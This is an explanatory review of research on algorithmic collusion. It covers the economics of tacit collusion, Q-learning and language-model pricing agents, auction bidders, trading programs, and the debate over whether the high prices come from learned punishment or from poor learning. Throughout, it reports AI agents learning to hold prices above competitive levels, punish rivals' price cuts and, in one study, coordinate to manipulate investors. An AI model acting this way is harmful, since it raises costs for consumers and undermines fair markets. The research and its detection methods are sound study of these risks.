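# Anticompetitive strategies that emerge among AI agents, and how to detect them

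## How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing software raises prices above the competitive level, though nobody designed it to. Legal scholars and economists took up the possibility in the 2010s, as sellers handed more pricing decisions to programs. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a count showing that by 2015 more than a third of the vendors behind some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) notes that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have since adopted pricing tools built on generative AI. Sellers usually want such programs only to make a profit. The worry is that two rival sellers' programs, each given only that goal, could settle on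 prices above the competitive level without exchanging a message.

Human sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement, and economists worked out how in the 1960s and 1970s. Their explanation requires only a little algebra.

### A small market

Much of the laboratory work on algorithmic collusion uses the same model of a market. Two sellers offer similar products, say two brands of headphones. In each period both choose a price at the same moment, collect their profits and see what the other charged. Then they do it again. Shoppers buy from one seller or the other, or buy nothing, and the fraction who buy from seller i is

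qᵢ = e^((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Economists call this logit demand. The two prices are p₁ and p₂, a is the quality of the products, and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different shoppers think the two products are. When μ is near zero, almost everyone buys the cheaper brand, but with a larger μ each brand keeps some loyal customers when it charges more. Seller i's profit for the period is (pᵢ − c)qᵢ, where c is the cost of one more unit. Calvano and colleagues set a = 2, c = 1, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0, and later researchers have mostly kept those values.

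A seller that raises its price a little earns more from each customer who stays but loses some customers. The two effects balance when p − c = μ/(1 − q). Solving this for both sellers at once gives a price of about 1.47, with each seller serving 47 percent of shoppers. This is the competitive price, also called the Nash price, at which neither seller could earn more this period by changing its own price alone. It is well above the cost of 1 because the brands differ, so a slightly cheaper rival would not take all of a seller's customers.

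Someone who owned both brands would calculate the price differently, because a shopper who switched from one brand to the other would still be their customer. They would lose only the shoppers who decided not to buy headphones at all. The condition becomes p − c = μ/(1 − 2q), which gives a price of about 1.925. This is the joint-monopoly price, which maximises the two sellers' combined profit. Any price above the competitive one is called supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

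| Situation | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Shoppers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 6% |
| Both charge the joint-monopoly price | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 27% |
| Seller 1 undercuts | 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.412 | 0.201 | 16% |

Both sellers earn about 50 percent more when both charge 1.93 than when both charge 1.47, but the high price would not hold in a market that opened for a single day. If one seller charges 1.93, the other earns the most in that period by charging about 1.66. It then takes 62 percent of shoppers and earns 0.412, while its rival's profit falls to 0.201. If the rival responds with its own best price, about 1.55, the first seller cuts its price again, and the cuts shrink until both prices settle at 1.47.

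### What repetition changes

When sellers compete repeatedly, one that cuts its price today can lose future profits. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) gives the simplest strategy that exploits this. A seller starts at the high price and keeps charging it as long as every seller has always done so. If anyone charges less, the seller switches to the competitive price permanently. This is an example of a reward-punishment strategy, which responds to high prices with high prices and to a price cut with low prices.

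Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. Suppose both sellers follow Harrington's strategy at the joint-monopoly price. A seller that sticks to it earns 0.3375 every period, which is worth 0.3375/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that undercuts earns 0.4117 once and 0.2229 in every later period, worth 0.4117 + 0.2229δ/(1 − δ). Sticking to the high price is at least as good when

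δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39

Calvano and colleagues likewise put the threshold at about 40 percent for this market. They gave their algorithms a discount factor of 0.95, at which keeping the high price is worth 6.75 and undercutting is worth only 4.65.

The threshold rises with the number of sellers. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, considers identical products, where a seller that undercuts by a penny takes every customer. With n sellers the threshold is then 1 − 1/n: one half for two sellers and two thirds for three. When there are more sellers, each has a smaller share of the collusive profit to lose by undercutting and more of its rivals' business to gain. The threshold also rises in the headphone example. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) computes a competitive price of 1.33 and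 a joint-monopoly price of 2.05 for four sellers, and repeating the calculation above with those prices gives a threshold of about 0.56.

These thresholds are all easy to meet. A discount factor of 0.39 corresponds to an interest rate of roughly 150 percent per period, and a seller that can revise its prices every day is far more patient than that.

Punishment need not last forever. Ivaldi and colleagues say it must cost the undercutter more than it gained by undercutting, and the sellers who carry it out must find it in their interest to do so when the time comes. Returning to the competitive price meets the second condition because no seller can gain by changing its price alone. It also meets the first. One period at the competitive price of 1.47 instead of the high price of 1.93 costs a seller 0.115 in profit. With a discount factor of 0.95, that loss is worth 0.109 at the moment of undercutting,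 which is more than the 0.074 gained. One period of competition is therefore enough punishment in this market, provided both sellers expect it and expect the high price to return afterwards.

That proviso matters because charging 1.47 in every period is also stable, as are many prices in between. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory identifies the outcomes that could last but is little help in predicting which one a given industry will reach. Human sellers can at least guess at each other's intentions, but pricing programs may have no information about the market or about each other. Researchers have had to run such programs to find out whether they end up at the high price.

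### Measuring how far prices have risen

To compare one experiment with another, researchers place average profit on a scale from competition to monopoly:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − competitive profit)

This is the collusion index, which is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the joint-monopoly profit. Suppose both headphone sellers charge 1.70, about halfway between the two benchmark prices. Each earns 0.304, so the index is (0.304 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71. The index is well above one half because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. An index of 0.8 or 0.9 therefore does not mean that prices have nearly reached the monopoly level.

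Experimenters often restrict algorithms to a short list of prices, and the competitive price may fall between two entries. In the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, algorithms that settled on the nearest listed price above the competitive one would already score about 0.12 on the profit index. Lee points out that the index can also fall below zero at very high prices, because shoppers stop buying. If both sellers charged 2.50, each would earn 0.160 and the index would be about −0.55, a score one might expect from a price war. Lee therefore reports a second index based on prices.

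### High prices, collusion and the law

People discussing this subject often conflate high prices, tacit collusion, explicit collusion and illegal agreements. Sellers can charge high prices without an illegal agreement, and they can also make an illegal agreement that fails to raise prices.

A high price alone doesn't show how sellers keep it high, and outside the laboratory it is hard even to tell whether a price is high. An observer can see the price of headphones but has to estimate costs and shoppers' tastes. If μ were 0.5 instead of 0.25, with everything else the same, the competitive price would be 1.80. An observer who assumed 0.25 would think that price was most of the way to the monopoly price.

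A price known to be supracompetitive can have causes other than collusion. Harrington gives the example of a government price floor, perhaps one that a seller lobbied for, which keeps prices up without any collusive arrangement. Prices can also be high because pricing software works poorly. Calvano and colleagues discuss an early simulation by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak in which algorithms produced less than the competitive benchmark and so raised prices. The effect was even larger for algorithms that had no memory and no concern for the future. Those algorithms could not have been punishing anyone, so the high prices look like a failure to learn.

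A single seller may also be responsible for high prices. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (Hartline, 2026) discusses a theoretical result in which one seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution, the other learns the best reply, and both earn a sizeable share of monopoly revenue. Hartline argues that this isn't collusion, because collusion takes at least two sellers and the second only responds sensibly to the demand it faces. The first seller's conduct is still non-competitive, and Hartline thinks regulators should worry about it, though they may struggle to tell such a seller from a naive one.

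In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high because of how each expects its rivals to react, with no agreement or message between them. Harrington defines collusion by the link between what a seller charges now and what its rivals will charge later, and treats high prices as the result. Explicit collusion relies on an agreement or communication, as when sellers meet or write to each other to settle what to charge.

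Whether an agreement between sellers is illegal depends on statute. Representatives of Pope Paul II and King Ferdinand of Naples explicitly agreed to restrict competition in the sale of alum, but they broke no antitrust statute like the Sherman Act, the first US federal antitrust law, which was passed more than four centuries later, in 1890. Today, US and EU law targets agreements or something close to them, so sellers who collude tacitly may break no law. Ivaldi and colleagues suggest that lawyers would do better to call tacit collusion "tacit coordination".

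Research on algorithms has made this vocabulary somewhat less clear. In 2024 the economists Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn proposed using the term algorithmic collusion whenever learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes "without human design to produce those outcomes". They thought it too early for a more precise definition, and Fish and colleagues adopt their wording. The definition covers both programs that punish price cuts and programs that overcharge by mistake. The argument for including both is that customers pay the same either way; *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, a study of simpler learning algorithms, quotes Abada and co-authors to that effect. Calvano and colleagues argue against it that a firm would soon drop software that was badly failing to maximise profit, but would have no reason to complain about software that holds prices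 up by punishing rivals. The broad definition is more useful for describing what happened in an experiment, but judging whether the high prices would last, or what would bring them down, requires knowing how the programs sustain them.

### Two kinds of pricing program

Q-learning, which the computer scientist Watkins introduced in 1989, is a trial-and-error method. The program keeps a table with an estimate, Q(s, p), of the long-run value of charging price p in situation s. In the baseline design of Calvano and colleagues the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries in the table. After each period the program corrects the one entry it has just used:

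new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [ π + δ × max Q(s′, p′) ]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the table's highest value for any price p′ in that situation. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. If the old entry is 5.00, the profit is 0.34 and the best value in the new situation is 5.20, then with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95 the entry rises to 5.04. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes it tries a random price in order to learn, and it does this less often over time. Because it remembers last period's prices, it can learn to respond differently to a rival's low price than to a high one, which allows it to punish price cuts. Under suitable conditions, a lone Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best strategy. This is no longer guaranteed when two Q-learners share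 a market, because each is learning about a rival that keeps changing.

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads a description of the situation and chooses the price. In the experiments of Fish and colleagues, the model receives a new prompt each period with instructions to maximise long-run profit and avoid prices above a certain ceiling. The prompt also gives the cost of a unit and lists the prices, and the agent's own sales and profits, for up to 100 past periods. It doesn't include the demand formula or any hint that the model should match or punish its rival. The model explains its reasoning, writes down plans and insights, and sets a price. The program copies those notes into the next prompt because the model otherwise retains nothing between calls. Because the model has already been trained on a vast amount of human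 writing, it can set a plausible price in the first period, whereas a Q-learner starts with an arbitrary table and may need hundreds of thousands of periods to fill it in usefully.

Both kinds of program act for a single owner in a setting that other owners' programs help to shape, as do programs in many areas besides pricing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of risks from interacting AI systems, treats markets as the standard case of unwanted cooperation. Systems may learn to collude because collusion is profitable, whatever their developers intended. The survey also covers the opposite problem, in which agents fail to cooperate when they should. According to that discussion, a remedy that requires every agent to run the same algorithm, or that rewrites the agents' objectives, will probably fail when private parties build the agents independently. The same difficulty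 applies to pricing programs. *Worse Together* (2026) gives an example of failed cooperation from simulations in which users' requests compete for shared resources. Groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. In the headphone market, too, each owner can inspect and correct only one of the two programs, and the price depends on both.

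## Simulations in which learning algorithms raise prices

Computer scientists had seen learning algorithms raise prices before 2020, but most recorded the prices without examining the strategies behind them. Calvano and colleagues tested whether such programs would learn to punish price cuts. They had two Q-learning programs compete in the small market described above until their behaviour settled, and gave them no information about demand or each other.

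### The baseline experiment

Each program chose one of 15 equally spaced prices, from 1.43 (just below the competitive price) to 1.97 (just above the joint-monopoly price). It remembered one period and had a discount factor of 0.95. Its table started with the values that would be correct if the rival chose prices at random forever.

At the start, the rival chooses at random. In period t, a program ignores its table with probability e^(−βt) and picks any of the 15 prices at random. In the version of the experiment that Calvano and colleagues study most closely, β is 0.000004 and the learning rate is 0.15. With those settings, a program picks at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, 14 percent of the time after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million. These random picks alone update each of the table's 3,375 entries about 20 times.

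A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions reached that point, after about 400,000 periods when the programs explored little and several million when they explored a lot. Because chance affects each session, the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for every combination of settings.

The collusion index averaged 0.85. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when the researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, so the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of these settings. Prices rarely reached the full monopoly level. The two programs charged the same constant price in 28 percent of sessions and different constant prices in another 37 percent. In the rest, prices cycled, usually repeating every two periods.

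With three sellers the index fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56. Theory predicts a fall, but part of this fall reflects poorer learning. The table grows to around 50,000 entries with three sellers and over 750,000 with four, so the same amount of exploration visits each entry less often. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more exploration and a lower learning rate, the index rose to about 0.75. Early laboratory experiments with people found tacit collusion often with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four. In some later experiments, groups of three or four people did about as well as the algorithms.

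Punishment can deter price cuts only if sellers remember past prices and give enough weight to future profits, so Calvano and colleagues also removed these conditions. With a discount factor of 0.35, just below the threshold of 0.39 for Harrington's strategy, the index dropped to 0.16. Programs with no memory of past prices scored only slightly more than the 0.12 that the coarse price list alone can produce. The index gradually rose again as the discount factor fell further towards zero, although a seller with no interest in the future has no reason to hold back from undercutting its rival. Calvano and colleagues think this happens because a lower discount factor makes the table update faster, which can disrupt learning.

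### Forcing a price cut

The most influential part of the paper tests what happens when one seller undercuts the other. After the programs have settled, both charge their usual prices in period 0. In period 1 the researchers force one program to charge less, while the rival, which has no advance information about the cut, still charges its usual price. From period 2 onwards both programs follow their own tables again, and the researchers record their prices.

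The commonest price on which both programs settled was 1.78. From there, three of the forced cuts had these average results:

| Forced price in period 1 | Rival's price in period 2 | Undercutter's price in period 2 | Change in undercutter's discounted profit | Sessions in which the cut lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74 | about 1.54 | about 1.55 | −3% | 98% |
| 1.58 | about 1.54 | about 1.55 | −3% | 96% |
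| 1.43 | about 1.54 | about 1.56 | −4% | 99% |

The rival cuts its price by about 13 percent whether the other program undercuts it by 0.04 or by 0.35. Both prices then rise gradually and in most cases return to their original levels after five to seven periods.

The demand formula shows why undercutting doesn't pay. At a price of 1.78, each seller earns 0.323 a period. A seller that cuts its price to 1.58 earns 0.355 in that period, a gain of 0.032. In the next period, with both prices near 1.55, it earns 0.249, which is 0.074 less than before the cut. That loss is more than twice the gain, and profits take several more periods to recover.

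Calvano and colleagues argue that this fall and recovery in prices reflects punishment, rather than the way any stable system might settle after a disturbance. Such a system would drift straight back, whereas after a small cut both prices first fall well below the cut price. They also argue that, because the rival's price was still high in period 1, the undercutter would have had little reason to charge 1.55 in period 2 unless its table had come to reflect the coming retaliation. Across the different settings for learning and exploration, harsher retaliation was also correlated with higher profits (0.76).

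Calvano and colleagues never saw Harrington's strategy of permanent punishment emerge. Programs that explore at random eventually undercut each other by accident, and permanent punishment would then keep them at low prices. In 92 percent of sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible pairs of prices.

In about half of the sessions, each program's strategy was the best reply to the other's, so neither could have earned more by changing its strategy. On average, the programs gave up only 0.2 percent of their profit. But they very rarely had the best reply to every possible pair of prices, including pairs that don't normally occur. The condition from Ivaldi and colleagues that sellers must find it worthwhile to carry out a punishment therefore held only approximately.

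*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) says this test made the paper a landmark for competition policy, though critics have since argued that the high prices reflect failed learning.

### Sellers that take turns

*Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) has two sellers' programs take turns setting prices, since they are unlikely to change them simultaneously in practice. The two products are identical, so the cheaper seller gets every customer, and a fraction 1 − p of shoppers buy at price p. Production costs nothing, which makes the joint-monopoly price 0.5. On its turn, a Q-learning program observes the rival's current price and chooses its own. It needs no record of earlier prices, because the rival's current price will stay in force for the coming period.

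With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in what Klein calls a collusive equilibrium, where profits are above the competitive benchmark and neither program could do better by changing its strategy. In 241 of those runs the price was 0.5. When Klein forced one program to cut its price in these 241 runs, prices spiraled down and then returned to 0.5 within a few periods, at a net loss to the program that had cut. In each run the price jumped back in one step. The jumps came at different times, so the average price across runs recovered gradually, as it had for Calvano and colleagues.

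When Klein allowed 25 prices, however, almost no runs reached an equilibrium. The programs undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped to a high price, and then the descent began again. Economists call these Edgeworth price cycles and have observed them in retail petrol markets. Within a run, the same program always made the jump. It then sold nothing until its next turn, while its rival benefited from the higher prices without ever having to jump. Average profits still stayed above the competitive benchmark. The programs therefore kept prices high with either price list, but they reached a stable collusive price mainly when they had few prices to choose from.

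Klein also compared the programs with people who had played the same kind of game in a laboratory, and the programs did no better.

### Sellers that cannot see each other's choices

One proposed remedy for algorithmic collusion is to hide rivals' choices from the programs. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), by the same team as the 2020 paper, simulates a market where sellers have only indirect evidence of what their rivals do. Two sellers each decide how much to produce, and the price equals a demand level minus their total output. The demand level is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Competitive sellers would produce 100 units each, and sellers maximising joint profit would produce 75 each.

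Each program sees only last period's price. If the price is 20 lower than usual, demand may have been weak, or the rival may have produced 20 extra units. A program that ignores low prices makes it easy for its rival to overproduce, but one that responds to them will sometimes start a price war when the cause was weak demand. Because each program remembers only one period, it cannot count how long a price war has lasted.

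The programs learned a strategy that handles both problems. On average, the lower the last price, the more they produced, but the increase was small enough that the next price was higher. They responded less strongly to that higher price, so the price war faded without the programs having to keep count. When Calzolari and colleagues forced one program to overproduce, the other responded in this way. It responded more strongly when demand was low, because the price then fell too low for weak demand alone to explain.

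The collusion index was 0.76, compared with 0.84 when the programs could see each other's output and demand was constant. Random demand accounts for some of that difference. Hiding output lowered the index by an estimated 0.09, or 0.17 when demand could range from 250 to 350. This weakened collusion but did not end it, and it led to price wars after weak demand, although no seller had overproduced.

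### Bidders in advertising auctions

Buyers can also collude, by keeping their bids low. Websites sell advertising space through huge numbers of automated auctions, and many advertisers use bidding software. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two Q-learning bidders that both value an item at 1 and can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the loser's bid. Competitive bidders would bid 0.95 in either. After a million auctions, the seller's average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price auction and 0.24 in the first-price auction.

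These bidders kept no record of past bids. Each stored only one value for each of its 19 possible bids, so it could not follow a rule like "bid high if my rival bid high last time". Calvano and colleagues' programs priced almost competitively without a memory, but these bidders still held revenue to a quarter of the competitive level.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations. They limited exploration to neighbouring bids, in case the bidders were failing to find better ones, but this changed little. They also started the bidders at low bids in both first-price and second-price auctions. With enough exploration, the second-price bidders went back to competing, while the first-price bidders kept their bids low.

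They concluded that this happens because the winner of a first-price auction has an incentive to win by as little as possible. Suppose both bidders bid 0.20, so that each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. One tries 0.25, wins every auction and earns 0.75. The other now earns nothing, so its estimate of what 0.20 earns falls and it tries other bids. If it also settles on 0.25, they split the auctions again and earn 0.375 each, slightly less than the original 0.40. Their old estimates for 0.20 can now be higher than what they are earning, and both drift back down. In a second-price auction, a high bid costs the winner nothing extra, so the bidders have no incentive to lower their bids.

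When Google moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price format in 2019, it also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. In the simulation, this information made first-price bidding competitive. A bidder that knows its rival bid 0.25 can work out that a bid of 0.20 would have earned nothing, so it lowers its estimate of what 0.20 earns without trying it. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) ties the low revenue to specific implementations in which both bidders run the same kind of Q-learning. Fish and colleagues later put language-model agents into the same auction.

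### Speculators in securities markets

Calvano and colleagues noted that trading programs could get far more practice than shop-pricing programs, because millions of trading periods could pass in days or even hours. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied speculators with private information about a security's value. According to Yang's (2025) workshop discussion of the paper, the model is a repeated version of Kyle's 1985 trading game. In that game, an informed trader's orders push the price towards the security's true value, so heavy trading reveals the information. A group of informed traders would earn the most if they all traded sparingly, but each would gain by trading more than the others.

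Dou and colleagues first worked out what fully rational speculators would do and then replaced them with reinforcement-learning programs. The programs sustained supracompetitive profits without agreeing or communicating, and they made the market less efficient. The paper identifies two ways this can happen. In the first, a price-trigger strategy, traders hold back until a price move suggests that another trader has stopped doing so, and then they trade aggressively. In the second, according to Fair Observer's summary, the algorithms have the same learning biases, which can lead them to trade alike without punishing anyone.

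Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) covers later research from the same group, reporting that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

### Steering buyers towards sellers that cut prices

An online marketplace could reward price cuts through its rules for which sellers shoppers see first. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) examines such rules using theory and simulations with Q-learning sellers. In a 2020 draft, as summarised by Klein, the marketplace kept a seller prominent for longer if its behaviour looked like a departure from a collusive arrangement. This made the sellers compete harder, and both shoppers and the marketplace gained, so a marketplace might adopt the rule out of self-interest.

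The headphone example shows why it matters how long the prominence lasts. A seller that undercuts the joint-monopoly price earns 0.412 instead of 0.337 until its rival retaliates. Suppose a marketplace rule protected that higher profit for T periods. Under Harrington's strategy, sticking to the high price would then pay only if

δ^T ≥ 0.39

With one period of protection, the threshold is the same as before. With two, the discount factor must be at least 0.63 for sellers to keep to the high price. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 would keep to it if protection lasted 18 periods, but not 19. The calculation leaves out the extra customers that prominence would bring, which would make undercutting attractive with shorter protection.

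### Training time, identical programs and changing markets

In a simulation, researchers can read a program's whole strategy from its table and be sure that nobody told it to collude. This allowed Calvano and colleagues to establish that simple programs can reach high prices by themselves, and that they respond to a price cut with a temporary cut of their own. It is much less certain that programs in real markets would do the same.

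One reason is how long the programs take to learn. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, programs with settings in the middle of the range tested took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of this research, argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. But profits begin to rise long before behaviour settles, and a firm could train its program in a simulated market before using it.

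Training in advance is less useful when a program meets a new partner, because programs learn to coordinate with a particular one. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. In the market with hidden output, the index fell from about 0.75 to 0.40 and passed 0.60 again within a few thousand periods. A firm that trained its program in advance would therefore still earn lower profits at first, but for a much shorter time than if it had started with an untrained program.

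Most of these experiments also pair a program with a copy of itself, although rival firms may well buy different software. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Two such programs learned to collude faster than ordinary Q-learners, at slightly lower profits. When one of them faced an ordinary Q-learner, it exploited the slower program instead of colluding. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) avoids pairing copies by drawing two pricing programs from a pool and drawing again if they are identical or have trained together.

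The simulated markets also change very little, though Calvano and colleagues tested some changes one at a time. When one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, the index was still 0.71. Random swings in demand lowered it to between 0.70 and 0.80, depending on their size. It fell below 0.60 when a seller entered and left the market at random, and in that case undercutting was often profitable. They didn't test lasting changes in one seller's costs that its rival cannot see. A seller whose costs have fallen has a legitimate reason to charge less, and its rival would have to decide whether to retaliate.

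*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies a different kind of program, one that estimates a demand curve from noisy sales figures and then sets the price that looks most profitable. If the programs include rivals' prices in their estimates, prices settle at the competitive level. If they all ignore rivals' prices, prices still become competitive as long as the programs never stop experimenting, but if experimentation fades, prices can end up anywhere from near the competitive level to near the collusive one. In this model, a program that includes rivals' prices earns more than one that ignores them, so sellers have a reason to choose the kind that brings prices down.

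## Why the simulated prices rise: punishment, poor learning or commitment

Calvano and colleagues attribute the high prices in their simulations to learned punishment. Economists and computer scientists have since proposed other explanations. The programs may stop experimenting before they learn that undercutting is profitable, or they may experiment in step with each other and so overestimate how much a high price earns. One seller may commit to a pricing strategy that makes a high price the other seller's best reply, or both sellers may take advice from the same model. Any of these can produce a high collusion index, so researchers have to look inside the programs or interfere with them to tell the explanations apart.

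### Punishment in a market with two prices

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel shrink the headphone market until they can list every strategy. Each seller can charge only the competitive price of 1.47 or the joint-monopoly price of 1.93. Its profit in a period is then:

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges the high price | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
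| Seller charges the low price | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

Each seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival charges, but both earn more when they both charge the high price than when they both charge the low one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A Q-learning program that remembers one period can face four situations, so it has 16 possible strategies. With a discount factor of 0.95 and little exploration, three of these give neither seller a reason to switch if both use the same one. The first is always charging the low price, the second is Harrington's permanent punishment, and the third is "win-stay, lose-shift", which charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period and the low price otherwise. If one of two sellers using win-stay, lose-shift cuts its price, both charge the low price for the next period and then return to the high one.

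In 41 percent of 1,000 simulated runs, both programs ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift. Another 2.4 percent ended with permanent punishment, and 3.6 percent with both programs always charging the low price. In the other 53 percent, at least one program could have earned more with a different strategy. Both sellers nonetheless charged the high price about 75 percent of the time. The runs that ended in a punishing strategy (win-stay, lose-shift or permanent punishment) can account for less than three fifths of that high pricing.

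The same simulations also contain evidence that programs learn to punish. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable only once each program explores less than 29 percent of the time, which happened after period 12,308. Almost no runs had settled on it by then, but many did soon afterwards. The share of runs ending in a punishing strategy rose from 46 to 55 percent when exploration faded a hundred times more slowly, and fell to 1 percent when it faded a hundred times faster. If lack of experience were the whole explanation, more exploration should have made these strategies rarer.

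Den Boer and colleagues also show how the forced price-cut test can mislead. Suppose seller 1 charges the high price unless it undercut its rival last period, in which case it charges the low price again. Seller 2 charges the high price unless its rival undercut it last period. If an experimenter forces seller 1 to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and the high price after that. The cut loses seller 1 money if its discount factor is above 0.27. This looks like punishment, but seller 1 never responds when seller 2 undercuts it. Seller 2 could earn 0.3679 instead of 0.3375 by charging the low price in every period, so the high price lasts only because seller 2 hasn't learned this. Repeating the test with a forced cut by seller 2 would show that seller 1 doesn't punish cuts.

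Den Boer and colleagues also want tests with lasting price cuts and with price increases. The economists Epivent and Lambin found that Calvano and colleagues' programs punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it. Calvano and colleagues call this puzzling in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023), but they point out that a strategy of permanent punishment also responds to price increases and still counts as collusion.

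### Programs that stop experimenting too soon

In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulate simple learning programs that operate batteries, buying and selling stored power. The programs receive only past market prices and their own profits, yet they quickly reach outcomes that look collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration, rather than sophistication, could be the cause. They suggest that a regulator could make such a market more competitive by intervening while the programs are still learning.

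Exploration matters so much because an ordinary Q-learner learns only what it earned at the price it just charged. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) calls this asynchronous learning and compares it with synchronous learning, in which the program also works out what its other prices would have earned.

Suppose both sellers in the two-price market charge the high price. An asynchronous program records a profit of 0.3375 and does not update its estimate for the low price, even if that estimate dates from when the rival was also charging the low price. A synchronous program also records that the low price would have earned 0.3679, so it soon undercuts its rival. *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, an earlier version of the research by Asker and co-authors, reports that among programs that give no weight to future profits, synchronous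 ones price competitively, while asynchronous ones can end up close to the monopoly price. The threat of retaliation cannot explain these high prices, because the programs ignore future losses.

Calvano and co-authors reply in *Genuine or spurious?* that these high prices come from how Asker and co-authors make their programs explore. Each program starts with far too high an estimate of what each price will earn. When a price earns less than its estimate, the program lowers the estimate and tries another price, until the estimates match what it earns. Calvano and co-authors compared this method with their own random exploration in a market where the products are identical, a unit costs 1 and shoppers pay up to 2. Programs without memory that explored at random almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With inflated starting estimates, prices stayed well above cost.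 Programs that had a memory and explored at random priced competitively when they gave the future little weight, and earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit when they gave it enough weight.

They also note that a synchronous program needs some information about demand to calculate what untried prices would have earned. When Asker and co-authors gave synchronous programs a memory and made them weigh future profits, some still learned to collude. Learning from untried prices therefore seems to remove high prices caused by poor learning, but not all of those sustained by punishment.

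Lambin (2024) disputes the reply in *Less than meets the eye*. Lambin replicated the original headphone simulations and reports that programs without memory also charge supracompetitive prices there. That would mean punishment isn't needed to explain those prices. In the 2020 paper, however, programs without memory scored barely more than the coarse price list alone would produce. This conflict over the same market is probably the most important factual disagreement in the debate.

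### Choosing the software

Even if two Q-learners can learn to collude, sellers might not want to use them. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, a seller's profits after period 165 add less than 0.1 percent to the total value of its profits. The programs take hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. During the first 165, they choose almost every price at random, and they earn more than the competitive profit only because most of the prices available to them are above the competitive price. If the available prices were spread evenly around the competitive price, random pricing would earn 22 percent less than competing.

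Den Boer and colleagues tested Q-learning against Exp3, a standard method that is more likely to charge a price the more that price has earned in the past. Their sellers were more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9999, and were scored on a scale like the collusion index, but one that counts discounted profit from the first period. Two Q-learners scored 0.49 each. When one seller switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner fell to 0.26. When both switched, they scored 0.37 each. The choice of software is therefore also a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller does better by switching whatever its rival uses, but both do worse if both switch than if neither does.

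Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, extend this idea to the settings of a Q-learner. They gave two designers 1,000 combinations each of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor, and simulated all one million pairings. In every pairing but one, including all the highly collusive ones, at least one designer could have earned more by changing its own settings. In the remaining pairing, prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that high collusion requires the designers to choose their settings together, which would be explicit collusion. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* likewise says that the synchronisation in these simulations suggests a cartel agreement.

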